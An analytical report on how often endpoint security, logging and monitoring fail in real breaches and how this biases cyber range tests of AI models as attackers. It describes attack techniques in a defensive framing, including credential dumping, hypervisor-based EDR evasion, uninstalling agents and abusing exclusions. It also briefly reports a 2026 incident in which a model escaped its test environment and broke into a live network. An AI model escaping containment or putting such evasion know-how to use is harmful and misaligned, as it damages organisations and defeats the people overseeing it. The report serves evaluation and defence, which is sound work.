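# Misconfigured, disabled and detect-only security tools in real breaches, and what they mean for AI cyber range tests

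## Endpoint security tools and six ways they fail to protect

Endpoint security protects the individual machines on an organisation's network, such as laptops, desktops and servers, which are called endpoints. An endpoint agent is a program that runs on each machine, watches what happens there and can block some of it. The oldest agents were antivirus programs, which compared files with a list of known malicious ones. Endpoint detection and response (EDR) agents record behaviour, raise alerts when a pattern resembles an attack, and let a defender cut a machine off from the network remotely. *Endpoint Detection and Response (EDR)*, a glossary entry by the training firm CyberDefenders, gives the example of an attack that uses only legitimate programs. EDR can detect the suspicious sequence even though antivirus finds no malicious file.

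Intruders still get into organisations that own endpoint detection and response (EDR) tools, and often achieve their goals. In *How to shoot a silver bullet*, Simkunaite and Junghae (2023) write that within twelve months their firm, S-RM, responded to dozens of ransomware cases (attacks in which criminals encrypt a victim's files and demand payment) where the victim had an EDR tool and the criminals still succeeded. For the tool to protect an organisation, somebody has to install it everywhere, set it to block attacks, keep it running and read what it reports. This also matters for tests of AI models as attackers, because the people who build the simulated networks for those tests decide how well the defences work.

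### From a stolen password to an isolated machine

Windows holds the credentials of signed-in users in the memory of a process named LSASS (Local Security Authority Subsystem Service). Microsoft's *Detecting and preventing LSASS credential dumping attacks* (2022) explains that intruders want a copy of that memory because it can contain a domain administrator's credentials as well as the current user's. A domain administrator controls the whole Windows network, so an intruder with those credentials can move from machine to machine using ordinary administration tools. The intruder can make the copy, or "dump", with Task Manager, which comes with Windows.

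Suppose an intruder tries to steal sign-in credentials from the memory of an accountant's laptop. To detect the theft, the security agent has to be installed and running on the laptop. It also has to distinguish theft from routine activity, since Windows reads the same memory when it signs users in. Microsoft (2019) described a statistical model that triggers an alert by recognizing that theft tools, unlike ordinary sign-ins, make a predictable number of reads of a predictable size.

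Security teams can also write their own detection rules. MITRE, a US non-profit that catalogues attack techniques, outlines one in *Detection of Credential Dumping from LSASS Memory via Access and Dump Sequence* (2025). The rule flags an unusual process that opens LSASS with full access and then, within about five minutes, writes a dump file or changes the registry, the Windows database of settings. It uses five kinds of log record, so a team that collects only some of them cannot run it in full. It also needs a list of programs to ignore, because security products also read LSASS.

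Once the agent has recognised the theft, it stops it if the tool is in block mode. In detect-only mode, it raises an alert and lets the theft go ahead. Even a tool that can block will sometimes only raise an alert. *LSASS credential-dumping security* describes tests that AV-Comparatives ran on several business products in May 2022. According to the result Microsoft published for its own product, Defender for Endpoint on default settings blocked 11 of 15 ways of dumping the memory in the first run and raised alerts on three of the other four. Microsoft then improved the product, which blocked the remaining four in a retest. For an organisation running the earlier version, the outcome of those three thefts would have depended on whether somebody read the alert.

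The alert goes to a console run by the vendor or the organisation, along with telemetry, which is the logs and event records that show what happened on machines and networks. Microsoft Defender for Endpoint collects records of processes, network activity, sign-ins and file changes, keeps them for six months and groups related alerts into a single "incident" for an analyst to open. The laptop needs a working connection to send any of this. Microsoft warns that the record is also incomplete, because the sensor throttles large numbers of identical events.

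Larger organisations often feed these alerts into a security information and event management (SIEM) tool. In *To SOC or not to SOC*, written for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), David S explains that a SIEM takes in logs from many sources, correlates them, checks them against rules and produces alerts for people to sort. Those people make up the security operations centre (SOC), whose job, according to NCSC's *Building a Security Operations Centre (SOC)*, is to limit the damage from attacks that have already got past prevention. An organisation that cannot staff a SOC around the clock can pay for managed detection and response (MDR), in which an outside firm watches the alerts and responds to them. But David S cautions that external analysts may not know how a customer's systems fit together and may respond less promptly than internal ones.

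So an analyst has to be on duty, notice this alert among the others, know enough about the accountant's laptop to see that nobody should be copying LSASS on it, and have the authority to act. The analyst usually isolates the laptop. According to Microsoft's *Explain device actions*, this disconnects a device from the network but keeps its link to the Defender service, which continues to monitor it. The intruder loses access to the laptop, but any password already taken from it still works elsewhere until somebody changes it or disables the account.

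Security software can detect an attack and isolate the machine within minutes, without an analyst. In an August 2026 case study, Microsoft timed an attack at QNET, a direct-selling company, where a user had opened a malicious file. Two detection engines fired at 09:23:20, the software selected isolation at 09:25:02, and the machine was off the network at 09:25:28, 128 seconds after detection. Vendors pick their best cases for such accounts, and the automatic isolation covers only workstations enrolled in the service, not servers. People can also respond quickly. *CISA Red Team Tests Expose Cloud and Identity Gaps in Critical Infrastructure*, published by eWeek, describes an authorised attack by the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) on a water-sector organisation, whose SOC isolated the three affected workstations after about 10, two and 20 minutes.

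### Six failing states

If this chain breaks at any point, the intruder faces weaker protection than the vendor advertises. Here, "defence state" means the condition of an organisation's tools when the attack comes. There are six defence states besides fully working, each illustrated with an invented example.

*Absent* means that the machine has no working agent and is part of a coverage gap. A hospital might, for example, put agents on all its office computers but not on the old server that stores its X-rays, and an intruder could then work from that server. Sometimes the gap is an oversight, but Simkunaite and Junghae point out that vendors may offer no agent for old systems, and that most EDR tools cannot run on some appliances, such as the VMware ESXi hosts that run companies' virtual servers. They also describe a customer that had the tool on 99% of its machines, where an intruder got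 back in through the other 1%.

An agent can also be *disabled* by an intruder who stops, removes or blinds it. This usually takes administrator rights, which gives intruders another reason to steal passwords first. For example, an intruder with a stolen administrator password could uninstall the agent from a law firm's file server and start copying files five minutes later.

A tool in the *detect-only* state does everything except block. Vendors call this monitor, audit or passive mode, though the terms differ slightly in meaning. In Microsoft's passive mode, for instance, real-time scanning stops, but a separate setting can restore some of the blocking. Organizations have good reasons to start in this state, mainly the fear that a new tool will stop legitimate software. But a retailer might set its new tool to report only for a one-month trial and still not have ended the trial a year later.

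Settings can leave an agent *weakened* even in block mode. An exclusion tells the tool to ignore a particular file, folder or process. If an administrator excludes a database's folder from scanning to speed up the database, an intruder can keep attack tools there. Some protections also stay off until the owner turns them on. When Microsoft repeated the 15 LSASS thefts in-house with one optional rule switched on, that rule alone stopped all of them. AV-Comparatives noted at the time that organisations had to configure the rule themselves, so many customers could have lacked it without knowing.

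Tools are *unwatched* when they detect or block malicious activity but nobody responds. In several of their most damaging cases of 2023, Simkunaite and Junghae found alerts that would have revealed the attack to anyone monitoring them properly. The tools had even deleted malware and quarantined machines, but the criminals then tried something else. Blocking one action only delays the attacker, so someone has to respond in the meantime. For example, the alert about the accountant's laptop might arrive at 18:40 on a Friday, when the company's only analyst is away until Monday.

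*Unlogged* covers telemetry that an organisation never collected or kept too briefly. Without this data, detection rules have nothing to check during an attack, and investigators cannot reconstruct the attack afterwards. For example, a manufacturer that keeps logs for seven days and learns of a break-in thirty days after it happened cannot find out which machines the intruder reached. CISA found that an organisation it attacked with permission did not effectively collect, retain or analyse its logs. Logging can also fail silently, so David S suggests planting test markers in the log stream and raising an alarm when one fails to arrive.

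A single network can have several of these states at once. In July 2024, intruders entered a US federal agency through an unpatched mapping server. CISA's investigation found that the agency's EDR tool had detected one of the intruders' programs on that server four days later, but nobody at the agency had seen the alert. The intruders also moved to a web server that had no endpoint protection. The SOC caught them on 31 July, about three weeks after the intrusion began, when the EDR tool raised alerts on a database server.

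That agency could truthfully have said "we have EDR" on any day of those three weeks. The hospital, the law firm, the retailer and the rest could have said the same. A customer, insurer or regulator who wants to know whether the software protects anything has to ask what share of machines it runs on, in which mode, with what exclusions, who reads the alerts at night, and how far back the logs go. Buyers tend to overrate the software. UKAuthority's *NCSC updates guidance on security operations centres* quotes an NCSC architect on organisations that buy software with "laser dragons and security badgers" when they often need the right logs, a SIEM and some "keen eyes".

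A fully working tool does not guarantee safety either. Simkunaite and Junghae give the example of an intruder who logs in remotely with a stolen password, moves between machines using Windows Remote Desktop and spreads ransomware through the company's usual software-deployment tool. EDR is unlikely to flag any of these steps before the ransomware runs. Working defences lower an intruder's chances of success, but testers have to measure by how much.

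### Cyber ranges and the choice of defences

*Cyber Ranges*, from the US standards institute NIST, defines cyber ranges as interactive, simulated representations of an organisation's network, systems, tools and applications, connected to a simulated internet. Their traditional use is to train people and test products safely. AI testers now have a model act as the attacker in a range and record how far it gets.

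A cyber range contains only the defences its builders add, so leaving them out is also a choice, and testers have chosen very differently. In April 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) used a range with no active defenders or defensive tools for *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. In December, it used one with stronger security controls for *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). *AgentCyberRange* (2026) includes honeypots, which are decoys that reveal attackers who interact with them. *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (2026) pits the attacking model against an AI defender, but acknowledges that it probably overestimates how well the defender detects attacks, because the attackers were less stealthy than instructed.

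If the defences in a range are stronger than those of real organisations, the test understates how often an AI intruder would succeed outside the range. Weaker defences make the test overstate it, which is why AISI wrote in April that it could not say whether the model could attack well-defended systems.

The size of the bias depends on how many of the attacked organisations are in each failing state and how much more often the model succeeds against them. In an invented example, a model succeeds in 20% of attempts against working defences and 70% against failing ones, and 40% of the organisations it attacks have failing defences. A range with working defences would measure a success rate of 20%. Across the organisations it attacks, the model would succeed in 0.6 × 20% + 0.4 × 70% = 40% of attempts, twice the rate measured in the range. The bias is smaller if failing defences are rare or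 if the model does nearly as well against working ones, and the range can't understate the success rate of a model that always beats working defences.

### Kinds of evidence

Evidence on how common the failing states are comes first from incident response caseloads, the breaches that a single response firm investigated in a given period. These caseloads include only organisations that suffered a breach and called that firm, so their counts probably make failures look more common than they are among organisations at large. Official investigations, like CISA's at the federal agency, explain in far more detail how one breach unfolded, but a single breach cannot show how often failures occur.

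Authorised attacks on live organisations are closer to experiments, because the attackers know exactly what they did and can compare it with what the defenders saw. However, they cover few organisations. *CISA Red Team Fully Compromised Two Critical Infrastructure Orgs* (Paganini, 2026) summarises the CISA advisory of August 2026, which covers two. Vendors' product documentation reliably describes what each mode blocks but doesn't report how many customers use it.

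AI-driven intrusions are the most relevant evidence for this question. Booz Allen's *The Offensive Frontier* (2026) lists an espionage campaign that Anthropic reported in autumn 2025 and the Hugging Face incident of July 2026, in which a model escaped its test environment and broke into another company's live network. Only a handful of such cases exist so far, and they were not chosen to be representative.

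## How often incident responders find protection or logs missing

*Nowhere, man* (2026) is the latest Active Adversary Report from Sophos, a British company that sells endpoint agents and an MDR service. It covers 661 cases dated from November 2024 to October 2025. The breached organisation had unprotected systems in 29.35% of them, which works out at 194 cases, and missing logs were even more common. "Unprotected" presumably means that the machines had no working endpoint agent.

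Most of these organisations were small, with 84% employing fewer than 1,000 people and 56% employing 250 or fewer. Manufacturers were the largest group, at about a fifth. *It takes two* (2025), Sophos' report from the previous year, describes two ways that cases reach the company. Incident response cases come from organisations without Sophos' MDR service, which call because they suspect a breach or because their insurer sent them. MDR cases involve existing customers, and Sophos nearly always notices the problem first. In the newer report, 69% of cases (about 456) came from MDR customers and 31% (about 205) from incident response.

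Most organisations in the sample had therefore already paid someone to monitor at least part of their network, and the 29% figure mainly reflects them. Sophos doesn't break the figure down by type of case. If, for illustration, gaps were twice as common in incident response cases as in MDR cases, the rates would be about 45% and 22%.

Sophos recorded each case in 52 fields and publishes a redacted dataset on GitHub. According to Sophos' *アクティブアドバーサリーレポート* (2026), a Japanese-language post that accompanied the report, the dataset now covers 2022 to 2025. Sophos also gave its data to Verizon for its yearly Data Breach Investigations Report, so where the two reports agree, their figures come partly from the same breaches.

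### What an unprotected machine does to the others

An intruder can use one machine without an agent to encrypt files on protected machines. Sophos says unprotected systems are a big reason its MDR customers still suffer ransomware. The intruder runs the encryption program on the unprotected machine, where it reads documents from a protected file server over the network, encrypts them and writes them back. No malicious program runs on the server, so the agent there can observe only documents being read and written. Security firms call this remote ransomware, and Sophos' *Stopping real-world attacks* (2026) cites a Microsoft estimate that 70% of successful human-operated ransomware attacks use it.

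Old systems can be hard to protect. In the 2026 report, 13% of the Windows servers whose version Sophos could identify were past their end of life, and another 27% were close to it. But Sophos thinks that most of the unprotected systems it found could have had protection.

The share of cases with unprotected systems fell from 40% a year earlier (about 165 of 413) to 29% (194 of 661), but this is weak evidence that coverage improved. The number of such cases rose, and the caseload changed. Sophos added cases from Secureworks, a firm it bought in February 2025, and began to sell incident response by the hour. The hourly service brought in many small investigations of hijacked email accounts, where investigators have little reason to check which laptops lack an agent. The balance between MDR and incident response can't explain the fall, because MDR cases were about 70% of the total in both years.

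A bigger problem is that Sophos counts cases, not machines. An organisation with one unprotected server adds as much to the 29% as an organisation with no agents. Suppose every organisation has 200 machines and each machine independently has a 0.17% chance of lacking an agent. The chance that an organisation has at least one gap is then 1 − 0.9983^200, or about 29%. The Sophos figure is therefore compatible with agents on 99.8% of machines. It is also compatible with far worse coverage, because real gaps cluster. For example, a whole branch office or every old server may lack agents. At the same 0.17%, an organisation with 5,000 machines would almost certainly have at least one gap, so the case rate for small firms is a poor guide to the rate for large ones.

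One unprotected machine may be enough for an intruder, but Sophos doesn't report in how many of the 194 cases the intruder used one.

### Logs that nobody kept

Missing logs were the second most common finding in the miscellaneous category of Sophos's 2026 report. They ranked between missing or incomplete multi-factor authentication (a second proof of identity at sign-in), found in 59.46% of cases, and unprotected systems, found in about 29%. Sophos gives no percentage for missing logs, but it must fall between those two figures. The year before, it was 47%.

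For that earlier year, Sophos reported that logs were unavailable to investigators in 20% of cases, intruders had cleared them in 17%, and the organisation had kept them too briefly in 7%. Unavailability was still the leading reason for missing logs in the 2026 report, but retention problems had doubled. If that means the number of cases doubled, they make up about 9% of the newer caseload; if it means their share doubled, about 14%.

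Firewalls were the main cause of the increase. A firewall sits between an organisation's network and the internet and records the traffic between them. Many of the firewalls in the 2026 cases kept logs for only seven days by default, and some for only 24 hours. The median dwell time in incident response cases, meaning the time from break-in to detection, was five days. At that median, a firewall that keeps logs for 24 hours has already overwritten its record of the break-in when someone notices the intruder, and one that keeps them for seven days starts to overwrite it two days later.

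Without those logs, it is hard to tell what an intruder took. Sophos confirmed that data had left the network in 49.77% of ransomware cases and suspected it in about 4% more, and it blames most of the uncertainty on missing firewall logs. In 42.06% of all cases, investigators knew that the intruder had used a valid password or other credential to get in, but not how the intruder had obtained it.

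The published percentage for missing logs is, if anything, too low, because Sophos excluded incidents it couldn't understand well enough, and incidents with hardly any logs are hard to understand.

Sophos' press release *38% of “Fast” Ransomware Attacks in Report Occurred within 5 Days* (2023) reported that telemetry was missing in nearly 42% of 232 cases from January 2022 to June 2023. Those were all incident response cases, so the comparable figure for 2024 is 66%, not 47%. This is a large rise, unless Sophos changed what it counts when it moved from "telemetry" to "logs".

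The older data seem inconsistent about why telemetry was missing in some cases. The press release says intruders had disabled or wiped it in 82% of those cases, which leaves about 8% of all cases for other causes. Yet the full report behind it, *The 2023 Active Adversary Report for Security Practitioners* (Shier and Gunn, 2023), found that nearly a quarter of organisations had no suitable logs because of short retention, reinstalled machines or logging that nobody had configured. Both figures can be right only if one case can have several causes, or if they cover different periods, since the full report's breakdown of causes covers only the first half of 2023.

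### Organisations with and without a monitoring service

Sophos' two streams of cases allow a rough comparison between organisations that pay for monitoring and those that don't.

| Measure | Incident response cases | MDR cases |
|---|---|---|
| Logs missing, 2024 | 66% | 39% |
| Multi-factor authentication unavailable, 2024 | 66% | 62% |
| Ransomware as the type of attack, 2024 | 65% | 29% |
| Median dwell time, ransomware, 2024 | 4 days | 3 days |
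| Median dwell time, other attacks, 2024 | 11.5 days | 1 day |
| Median dwell time, all attacks, year to October 2025 | 5 days | 2 days |

Sophos attributes the 2024 differences to active monitoring. When analysts catch an intruder early, an attack that would have ended in ransomware is counted as a network breach instead. That is plausible, and it would explain why the gap in dwell time is so wide for attacks other than ransomware. Victims notice ransomware even without monitoring, but a thief who signs in with a valid password may go undetected for weeks unless somebody is looking.

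However, part of the gap comes from how cases enter the data. An MDR case opens when an analyst judges an alert serious. At an unmonitored organisation, the same break-in either grows until it does visible damage and becomes an incident response case with a longer dwell time, or is never discovered and isn't counted. MDR cases would therefore look shorter and milder even if monitoring didn't change how attacks ended. MDR customers may also be more careful in general. They lacked multi-factor authentication almost as often as the others did, which is some evidence against this, but it is only one measure of care.

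A cleaner comparison would require following similar organisations with and without monitoring and counting the breaches and losses in each group. Insurers are well placed to do this because they know which customers never made a claim, while response firms see few such organisations.

Shier and Gunn compare two similar attacks. In 2023 the Cuba ransomware group broke into two American organisations. One was an MDR customer, and the other had only a few Sophos tools and no formal monitoring. Within the first hour of each attack, the intruders tried to load the same driver, which can shut down security software. At the MDR customer, the agent deleted it. When machines there contacted a server that Sophos had already linked to the group, the MDR service opened a case. By about three hours into the attack, an analyst had isolated two suspicious machines and contacted the customer. The organisation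 was back to normal in two days and lost no data.

At the other organisation, the tools raised alerts about the intruders' programs, but nobody followed them up. Two weeks later, an employee on a night shift found encrypted files. By then the attack had reached 215 devices and nine accounts, and the intruders had stolen about 75 gigabytes of data, which they later published. Recovery took just over nine weeks. Sophos selected these two cases to make a point. The first organisation also had an agent that blocked the driver at the start, so comparing the two doesn't show how much of the difference was due to blocking and how much to having a person read the alerts.

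Monitoring also fails when the customer doesn't act on the advice. Another Sophos MDR customer had a firewall years out of support, and intruders came in through its remote-access service. The MDR team stopped them and advised the customer to update the firewall urgently and switch off remote access until then. The customer answered that an update would take two months and that it couldn't do without remote access. It also hadn't changed the password of an important account after intruders captured it in a breach 14 months earlier. Nine days after the team closed the case, a ransomware group used that account, killed the endpoint security processes and encrypted the entire network.

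Attackers prefer nights and weekends, which is Sophos' best-known argument for round-the-clock monitoring, but the preference is smaller than its figures suggest. In the 2026 report, intruders launched 88.10% of ransomware and carried out 78.85% of data theft outside local business hours. Sophos defines those hours as 8am to 6pm from Monday to Friday, which is 50 of the 168 hours in a week, so an attacker who picked a time at random would fall outside them 70% of the time. Measured against that baseline, the preference is slight for data theft. An organisation whose analysts work office hours would miss most attacks even if attackers chose their times at random.

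### Devices that cannot run an agent

Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026* (2026) discusses at length equipment that cannot run a security agent. Mandiant is Google's incident response firm, and the report draws on more than 500,000 hours of investigations in 2025. Mandiant's mix of clients differs from Sophos's, with technology companies the largest group at 17%, followed by the financial sector at 14.6%.

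The equipment includes the appliances staff use to connect from home, routers, and hypervisors such as VMware ESXi, which run many virtual servers on one physical machine. An organisation can still put agents on the virtual servers, and most of the protection described so far depends on this being enough.

Mandiant explains how intruders evade EDR when stealing the password database from a domain controller, the server that manages the accounts of a Windows network. All modern EDR tools watch for access to that file, but an intruder who controls the hypervisor can take a snapshot of the running domain controller, attach the copied disk to a new virtual machine and read the database there. The agent on the domain controller detects nothing because the intruder never opens the file on that server. Ransomware groups also use control of the hypervisor to encrypt the files that hold its virtual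 servers' disks, which disables all the servers at once, whether or not they have agents.

A suspected Chinese espionage group that Mandiant calls UNC6201 exploited these blind spots in a long campaign. It installed a backdoor named BRICKSTORM on appliances that don't support EDR and probably captured valid passwords there. It used the passwords to sign in to the system that manages the virtual servers, then cloned domain controllers and password vaults and took data from the copies while they were switched off. The average BRICKSTORM intrusion lasted 393 days.

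Attackers also use these devices as entry points. In the Sophos cases, about 16% of breaches began with a software vulnerability, and Sophos reports that 52% of the exploited vulnerabilities were in security appliances such as firewalls.

Organisations may not know that they have this gap. According to Mandiant, they often leave routers, hypervisors and similar equipment out of their inventories. Agent coverage is usually measured against the inventory, so a console can show 100% while whole classes of device have no agent. Mandiant also found that some intruders had added to the problem by creating virtual machines inside the victim's network that neither the inventory nor the security tools covered.

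Hypervisor logs could partly make up for a missing agent, because they record who signs in, takes snapshots and creates machines. But Mandiant finds that organisations often don't send these logs to their central logging system. Logs stored only on the affected equipment can be lost in an attack. In one Akira ransomware attack, the network logs were lost when the virtual servers were encrypted, and investigators had trouble working out what the intruders had stolen.

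### How long is long enough

Mandiant reports that many organisations keep logs for only 90 days to save money, and that even 360 days of logs would usually miss the start of a BRICKSTORM intrusion. EDR tools don't solve this because they typically keep detailed telemetry for only seven to 30 days, although they often keep the related alerts for 180 days or more. *M-Trends 2026*, a summary by the head of Mandiant's consulting business (Kutscher, 2026), concludes that an organisation with 90 days of logs can't see how such an intruder got in.

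That holds for BRICKSTORM, but most intrusions are much shorter. Median dwell time across Mandiant's 2025 investigations was 14 days. Organisations discovered 41.5% of intrusions within a week and another 20.1% within a month. A further 26.7% lasted between one and six months, and about 12% lasted longer. So 90 days of logs would reach back to the start of the intrusion in at least 62% of cases and fall short in at least 12%. Seven days, the firewall default that Sophos complains about, would fall short in about 58%. These figures apply if somebody saves the logs on the day of discovery. Logs saved later would fall short more often.

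Commercial products may also keep logs for too short a time. In its guide for business leaders, Sophos offers up to 30 days of logs on its firewall, with the option of more storage, and 90 days by default in its MDR service, which customers can extend to a year. The guide recommends keeping logs long enough for later investigation, but none of these periods would cover the average BRICKSTORM case.

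### Who notices the intruder

Mandiant also records how each victim first learned of the breach. In 2025, 52% found evidence themselves, up from 43% in 2024. An outside body such as the police or a security company told another 34%, and the remaining 14% heard from the attacker, usually through a ransom note. In ransomware cases, 44% of victims heard from the attacker and 41% found the breach themselves.

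In 48% of these breaches, the victim's own tools and staff didn't raise the alarm first. That figure combines several kinds of security software failure with attacks that working software missed, so it isn't a failure rate for security software. The other 52% includes breaches where employees noticed something odd as well as those where tools raised an alert. Mandiant's definitions don't make clear whether a warning from a hired MDR firm counts as internal or external.

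Selection biases Mandiant's caseload in both directions. The caseload leaves out many of the best detections, because an organisation that spots an intruder within an hour and handles it alone has no reason to call Mandiant. It also leaves out all undiscovered intrusions.

The median dwell time was nine days for breaches that organisations found themselves and 25 days for those they learned of from outside. The pattern partly reverses in ransomware cases, where the median was 12 days when the organisation found the intruder and five when the attacker made contact first. Attackers who encrypt everything within days reveal themselves before the organisation has had much time to find them, so the difference doesn't mean that looking for intruders slows detection.

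### From breached organisations to all organisations

All these counts come from breached organisations, which probably makes gaps look more common than they are. The firms that publish them also sell products and services to fix those gaps. The Sophos guide for business leaders follows most of its findings with a section on how Sophos products can help, and Sophos admits that its advice to let experts handle attackers may sound "self-serving". None of this makes the counts wrong, but vendors have reasons to emphasise problems that their products solve and to define them broadly.

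Selection by breach is easier to deal with, since one can correct for it by making an assumption about risk. Let *g* be the share of all organisations that have a coverage gap, and let *r* be how many times likelier an organisation with a gap is to suffer a breach than one without. Among breached organisations, those with a gap and those without then stand in the ratio *rg* to 1 − *g*. The share with a gap among breached organisations, *c*, is therefore

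*c* = *rg* / (*rg* + 1 − *g*)

A response firm reports *c*. Solving for *g* gives

*g* = *c* / (*c* + *r*(1 − *c*))

With Sophos' *c* of 0.2935 and an assumed *r* of 3, *g* is 0.2935 / (0.2935 + 3 × 0.7065), or about 12%. If gaps made no difference to the risk, *r* would be 1 and *g* would equal the observed 29%. The more dangerous gaps are, the rarer they must be to produce the same caseload, so *g* falls from 17% at an *r* of 2 to 8% at 5 and 4% at 10.

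The value of 3 is only an illustration, and strictly *r* has to measure the chance of ending up in the caseload rather than the chance of a breach. An organisation with poor coverage may never notice an intruder and so never call for help, which lowers *r*. An organisation with full coverage may stop the attack on its own, which raises *r*. Insurance data could help estimate *r* if the insurer records how well the software was deployed, not just whether the customer bought it. The result also applies only to organisations like those in the sample, which were mostly small and mostly paid for monitoring.

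The formula suits unprotected machines better than missing logs. It applies only to conditions that existed before the attack, which excludes logs the intruder wiped. Logs the organisation never kept do qualify, but their absence mostly hampers investigators afterwards, so *r* for them is probably closer to 1 and the correction smaller.

The same algebra puts an upper limit on how far coverage gaps alone could distort a cyber range test. Suppose that intruders attack organisations with and without gaps equally often, and succeed *r* times as often where there is a gap. Their overall success rate is 1 − *g* + *rg* times their rate against organisations without gaps. With *g* at 12% and *r* at 3, this multiplier is about 1.24, so a model that succeeds in 20% of attempts in a range with full coverage would succeed in about 25% of attempts outside it. A larger *r* means that each gap helps the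 intruder more, but also that there are fewer gaps, and the multiplier can never exceed 1 / (1 − *c*), which is about 1.42 for the 2026 figure and 1.67 for the previous year's 40%.

That ceiling is lower than the doubling in the earlier invented example, where 40% of all attacked organisations had failing defences. But human intruders carried out almost all the breaches it is based on, and an AI model might be better or worse at finding the one machine without an agent. The ceiling also covers only absent agents, and counting the other failing states could raise it.

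## How often intruders switch off security software

Intruders removed the victim's security software in 48% of the ransomware cases that Cisco's incident response team handled in 2024, according to Cisco Talos' *2024 Year in Review* (2025). They tried and failed in another 4% of cases, and didn't try in 31%. Talos, Cisco's security research group, couldn't determine what had happened in the remaining 17%.

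Figures on tampering can measure attempts, successes or avoidable successes. An attempt is any effort to stop, remove or blind a security tool or its logs. A success is an attempt that works, and an avoidable success is one that works only because of a setting the owner could have changed. For example, if a company uses the same administrator password on every machine, an intruder who learns it on one laptop can switch off the security agents on all the others. The company could have prevented this without buying anything.

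### Attempts and successes

In the introduction to its report, Talos writes that ransomware actors tried to disable security tools in most incidents and succeeded nearly 50% of the time. Its chapter on ransomware says they almost always succeeded, which is the better description of how attempts turn out. The figure in the introduction, 48%, is a share of all ransomware cases, including those where nobody tried. Among attempts with a known outcome, intruders succeeded in 48 out of every 52, or 92%.

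Intruders tried to switch off security software in 52% to 69% of cases, depending on how many of the undetermined cases were attempts. Even if all of those were failed attempts, the success rate would be 70% (48 of 69), and if all were successes, it would be 94% (65 of 69).

There are so few failures that chance could affect the success rate. These four rounded percentages could come from as few as 48 cases, in which case the 4% would be two cases. Failed attempts are also less likely to reach Talos, since an organisation whose tools kept running may not need outside help. If victims were three times as likely to call Talos after a successful attempt as after a failed one, the true success rate would be 80%, not 92%. If they were ten times as likely, it would be about 55%.

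Organisations in Talos' ransomware data had 9,860 employees on average, and the victims of one group, RansomHub, averaged more than 18,000. A few very large organisations can raise an average, but these victims were not mainly small firms without security staff. In most of the RansomHub cases, the intruders uninstalled endpoint protection on machines they had taken over, including critical servers.

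Like Sophos' count of unprotected systems, the 48% is a share of cases, not machines, so a case where intruders removed the agent from one server counts the same as a case where they removed it from 5,000.

### What the 82% figure measures

The 82% in the title of Sophos' *Cybercriminals Disabled or Wiped Out Logs in 82% of Attacks* (2023) is a share of the 42% of cases in which telemetry was missing. That is about 34% of all cases, or roughly 80, so the title's figure can't be compared directly with Talos' 48%.

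The 34% figure covers only cases in which intruders succeeded and left investigators with missing evidence. It omits failed attempts and cases in which intruders switched off an agent but investigators still had the records they needed. But it includes cases in which intruders deleted logs and left the protective software running. The share of cases in which intruders disabled the software could therefore be higher or lower than 34%.

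Shier and Gunn's full report, Sophos' *The song remains the same* (2023), lists disabled protection as the most common reason for missing telemetry in the first half of 2023, ahead of cleared logs and logs unavailable for other reasons. That ranking is probably based on the 80 cases from those six months in Sophos' *Active Adversary Report for Tech Leaders 2023* (2023). Sophos treats the lost telemetry largely as a side effect, because intruders disable protection software to avoid detection and this also stops the software from sending it.

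Intruders tamper with security software and logs about as readily in short attacks as in long ones. Sophos compared 85 attacks that lasted five days or less with 141 longer ones and ranked the techniques in each group. Disabling protection ranked fourth in the short attacks and fifth in the long ones, and clearing logs ranked fifth and sixth, respectively.

Sophos' 17% figure for 2024 counts cleared logs but not disabled protection, and it mostly covers customers with a monitoring service, so it doesn't show that tampering halved after 2023.

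There is also no good evidence that intruders are switching off security software more often. In *From the field to the report and back again*, a 2026 post for defenders, Cisco Talos writes that ransomware operators are "increasingly disabling security solutions", but the success rate it refers to is from 2024. Cisco Talos' *Ransomware in 2025* instead emphasises that intruders sign in with real accounts and use the remote access tools that administrators already use. An intruder whose activity looks like routine administration has less need to switch anything off, so the 2024 rate may not hold for later years.

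### Settings the owner could have changed

Talos partly blames the owners for the successful removals, because intruders exploited agents that were badly configured or could be removed without a password. But Talos doesn't report how many removals depended on such settings, so better configuration might have prevented anywhere from a small share to nearly all of the successes counted in the 48%.

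Microsoft's *Digital Defense Report* (2025) comes closer to counting attackers' avoidable successes. In 30% of the human-operated ransomware incidents Microsoft observed, attackers used exclusions to get past antivirus software. Microsoft describes attackers looking for exclusions that IT staff had made too broad, but an intruder with administrator rights may also be able to add a new one. The 30% figure doesn't separate the two cases.

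An exclusion leaves the agent running, so in most of these incidents the tool was presumably weakened rather than disabled, and the console would have shown a healthy agent throughout. Microsoft highlighted tampering with security products the year before and presents exclusions as this year's focus. This suggests that some attackers now prefer using exclusions the owner has already set to switching off the tool.

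| Source and cases | What the figure counts | Share of cases |
|---|---|---|
| Cisco Talos, ransomware, 2024 | Attempts to disable security tools | 52–69% |
| Cisco Talos, ransomware, 2024 | Successes | 48% |
| Sophos, all attack types, January 2022 to June 2023 | Successes that left telemetry missing | about 34% |
| Sophos, all attack types, 2024 | Successes in clearing logs | 17% |
| Microsoft, ransomware, 2025 report | Successes through an antivirus exclusion, mostly avoidable | 30% |

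The rows can overlap because one intruder may use an exclusion, remove the agent and clear the logs. Adding up the rows would therefore count some breaches several times.

### From working to disabled in one intrusion

A security agent is hardest to remove at the start of an intrusion, when the intruder may control only an ordinary employee's account. While the intruder looks for an account with more privileges, the agent can still block or report what it detects. Once the intruder has administrator rights, they can manage the agent like any other program. They remove it from the most important machines and then run the ransomware, which is the part of the attack the agent would have been most likely to recognise.

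Some intrusions have almost no early stage. In 69% of Talos' 2024 ransomware cases, the intruder got in with a valid account, and disabling security tools was often among the first things intruders did after logging in. In one case, a LockBit ransomware operator took over the account of an IT employee who was on holiday and used it to create an account with administrator rights over the whole Windows network.

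Defenders can also get little warning when one criminal breaks in and passes the access to another. Mandiant found that this hand-off sometimes took less than 30 seconds in 2025. The second intruder typically does more damage, for example with ransomware. An alert about the first intruder may look minor, but if an analyst leaves it until later in the day, the security agent may have stopped reporting by then.

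In a simple model, an intruder's chance of success depends heavily on when they disable the security agent. Suppose an intrusion takes ten steps that the agent could notice, and the agent has a 20% chance of ending the attack at each one. An intruder who never disables the agent gets through all ten with probability 0.8^10, or about 11%. If they disable it at the fourth step, only the first four steps are risky, and the chance rises to 0.8^4, or 41%. If they do so at the first step, the chance is 80%. These numbers are invented, and on a real network, agents on other machines would keep working. But a cyber range that prevents attackers from disabling agents would record an 11% success rate for an intruder who might achieve 41% or 80% if they could disable them.

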